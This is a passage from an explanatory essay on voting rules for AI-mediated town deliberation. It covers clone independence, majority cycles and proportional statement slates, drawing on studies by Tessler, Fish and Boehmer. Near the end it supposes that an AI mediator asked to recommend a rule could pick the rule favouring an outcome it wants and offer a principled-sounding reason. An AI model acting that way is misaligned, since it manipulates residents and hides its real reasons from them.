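| Four park supporters | Park | Flats | Original housing |

Seven of the nine residents rank the two housing plans next to each other. Instant runoff eliminates the flats, which have only two first choices. Those two votes go to the park, which wins 6 to 3. Yet if nobody had proposed the original housing plan, the flats would have beaten the park 5 to 4. The Schulze method elects the flats, as in the earlier comparison of voting rules, and so does ranked pairs.

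Delemazure measures how close two options are to being clones, for instance by the share of voters who would have to be removed to make them perfect clones. Here that share is two ninths. With four or more options, none of the three rules can guarantee protection in general unless the two are perfect clones. With three options, a weaker guarantee holds if the two are close enough to being clones.

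Results from real votes are more reassuring. Delemazure examined Scottish local elections, figure skating scores and votes in small deliberation experiments. The closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under the clone-independent rules. A town can therefore expect these rules to help with similar statements, but extra statements could still do harm.

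### How a new issue can create a circle of majorities

Independence of clones also does not protect against an option that raises a new issue. Leaving the pump house aside, suppose the residents favor housing over the park 5 to 4. A rival mediator then points out that teenagers have nowhere to play sports and proposes a sports hall.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
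| Three housing supporters | Housing | Park | Sports hall |
| Two housing supporters | Sports hall | Housing | Park |
| Four park supporters | Park | Sports hall | Housing |

Housing still beats the park 5 to 4, and the park beats the sports hall 7 to 2. But the sports hall beats housing 6 to 3, so whichever plan the town chooses, most residents would prefer another.

This can't happen if the plans differ on only one issue, such as how much of the plot to build on, and each resident prefers plans closer to their own ideal. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that in that case a middle position beats or ties every alternative. In the example, no plan can serve as the middle position, because each of the three is somebody's last choice. New issues make a circle possible, though not certain, and open entry makes new issues more likely.

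The Schulze method and ranked pairs resolve this circle by overriding its smallest majority, the 5 to 4 vote for housing over the park, so the park wins. Instant runoff eliminates the sports hall and elects housing. Under the Schulze method, proposing a sports hall that cannot win therefore changes the winner from housing to the park. Switching to instant runoff would prevent that here, but instant runoff also eliminated the flats in the previous example.

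If the town votes on two plans at a time instead, whoever sets the order can make any of the three plans win. If the town starts with housing and the park, housing wins that vote and then loses to the sports hall. If it starts with the park and the sports hall, housing wins in the end. If it starts with housing and the sports hall, the park does.

### Three ways to shorten the list

The town could **cap each faction at one statement**, with one for housing and one for the park. This prevents vote splitting and keeps the reading short, but somebody has to decide which faction a statement belongs to. If the flats count as a housing plan, the housing faction must choose between them and the original plan. Three of its five members prefer the original, so it goes on the ballot and loses to the park, although the flats would have won. If the organizer treats heritage as its own faction, the flats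 can go on the ballot too.

**Elimination rounds.** The town could remove the plan with the most last choices instead of the one with the fewest first choices. It would then eliminate the original housing plan first, since six residents rank it last, and the flats would beat the park. Both rules sound reasonable, but they give opposite results from the same rankings.

A large group can hold the rounds at separate tables. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, having an AI mediator write a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one is left. Each person has much less to read and can inspect the statements at every level. But suppose 100 residents care about heritage. If the organizer spreads them evenly, each table has one, and heritage may drop out of the statements in the first round. If they sit together, they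 fill ten tables and can keep it in the statements that go to the next round. Assigning seats at random would stop the organizer from choosing between these outcomes, but it would usually spread a minority thinly.

**A proportional slate.** The town could also publish a few statements that together represent the whole group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for producing them. A language model predicts how well a statement captures each person's view and writes new statements for groups of people who might agree. An algorithm adds one statement to the slate, assigns it to a share of the people, and repeats this for those who are left.

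If there are *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents about *n*/*k* people. The slate should satisfy *balanced justified representation*. A slate fails this condition if at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while all of them rate their assigned statements below it. If the model's answers are perfect, the algorithm always meets the condition, even when the alternatives include every statement anyone could write.

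For the nine residents, the number of statements determines how large a group must be to be guaranteed representation. With three statements, a group needs three members, so the two residents who care about heritage have no guarantee. With five statements, a group needs 1.8 members, so two are enough. If the organizer chooses three statements because five are too many to read, a concern shared by only two people may go unrepresented.

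Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion, with 100 US residents who explained their views and another 100 who rated the results. Three of the five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of hardship. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The researchers had used those same ratings to assign the statements in the way that gave the highest average, which makes the result look better. For a simpler slate, which GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, the figure was 78 under the same procedure. The more complex method therefore improved ratings slightly, but it also provides a guarantee that a single prompt cannot.

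Five statements can still be long. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a word budget for the whole slate. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people. With a budget of 180 words, the two residents who care about heritage would control 40.

In one test, the system condensed 41 people's suggestions for the American city of Bowling Green into a slate that could have any number of statements but no more than 164 words, or four per person. It received an average rating of 3.54 out of 6, compared with 2.76 for a slate of five statements with no word limit, even though such slates were usually two to three times as long. This suggests that a shorter text can represent a group better if the number of statements is flexible, but GPT-4o supplied the ratings, so the test doesn't show that the city's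 residents would have agreed.

Proportional space suits a report on what people think, but it can give too little room to a rarely mentioned consideration that would change the decision. If nobody mentioned that the soil is contaminated, the report would leave it out. The town would also still need a good voting rule, because housing supporters could split their votes if a proportional slate contained three housing statements and two park statements.

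The system also makes framing choices that residents never see. To find people with similar views, Fish and colleagues had a model summarize each person's answers, picked 50 points from the summaries at random, and had the model rate how strongly each person agreed with each point. A clustering program then grouped people by these ratings. If none of the 50 points concerned heritage, the program would have little basis for grouping together the two residents who care about it.

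### Is a public rule easier to check than a mediator's judgment?

If the town publishes anonymous rankings and the voting rule, anyone can repeat the count. Tessler and colleagues call the voting rule in their system a "transparent lever" because changing it alters how much weight minorities get in a way everyone can see. But residents can't check a mediator's decision to drop a statement in the same way. Boehmer and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's individual answers can depend heavily on the prompt, so a second run with different wording might drop another statement.

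But the count is only as reliable as the rankings that go into it, and in these systems a model predicts many of them. Boehmer and colleagues show that if predicted ratings can be wrong by one point in either direction, no method that relies on them can guarantee every large enough group a statement that falls less than two points short of what it could have had. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions so they can correct them. For nine residents, it would be simpler to drop the predictions and have everyone rank the statements.

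Fish and colleagues propose another check for important decisions, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants rate statements that other participants wrote, alongside the slate. They adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a large enough group that the slate fails to represent. The nine residents could each write one sentence, which would add little reading. But with a slate of three statements, the two residents who care about heritage would need a third person to share their objection.

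A fixed rule also limits the organizer's freedom if the town adopts it before anybody submits an opinion. An organizer who has already read the opinions can work out that instant runoff favors the park and the Schulze method favors the flats, then choose the rule that produces the result they want and give a principled-sounding reason for it. A mediator that has read the opinions could do the same if asked to recommend a rule.

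Competitors can plan around a public rule. If the town allows one statement per author, a faction can recruit more authors. A mediator with discretion could merge the duplicates, but it would then decide what counts as a duplicate, and it might treat the flats as just another housing plan. If the list is short, the town can leave similar statements on the ballot and use the Schulze method. For a longer list, it could let a mediator propose which statements to merge, but require both authors to consent.
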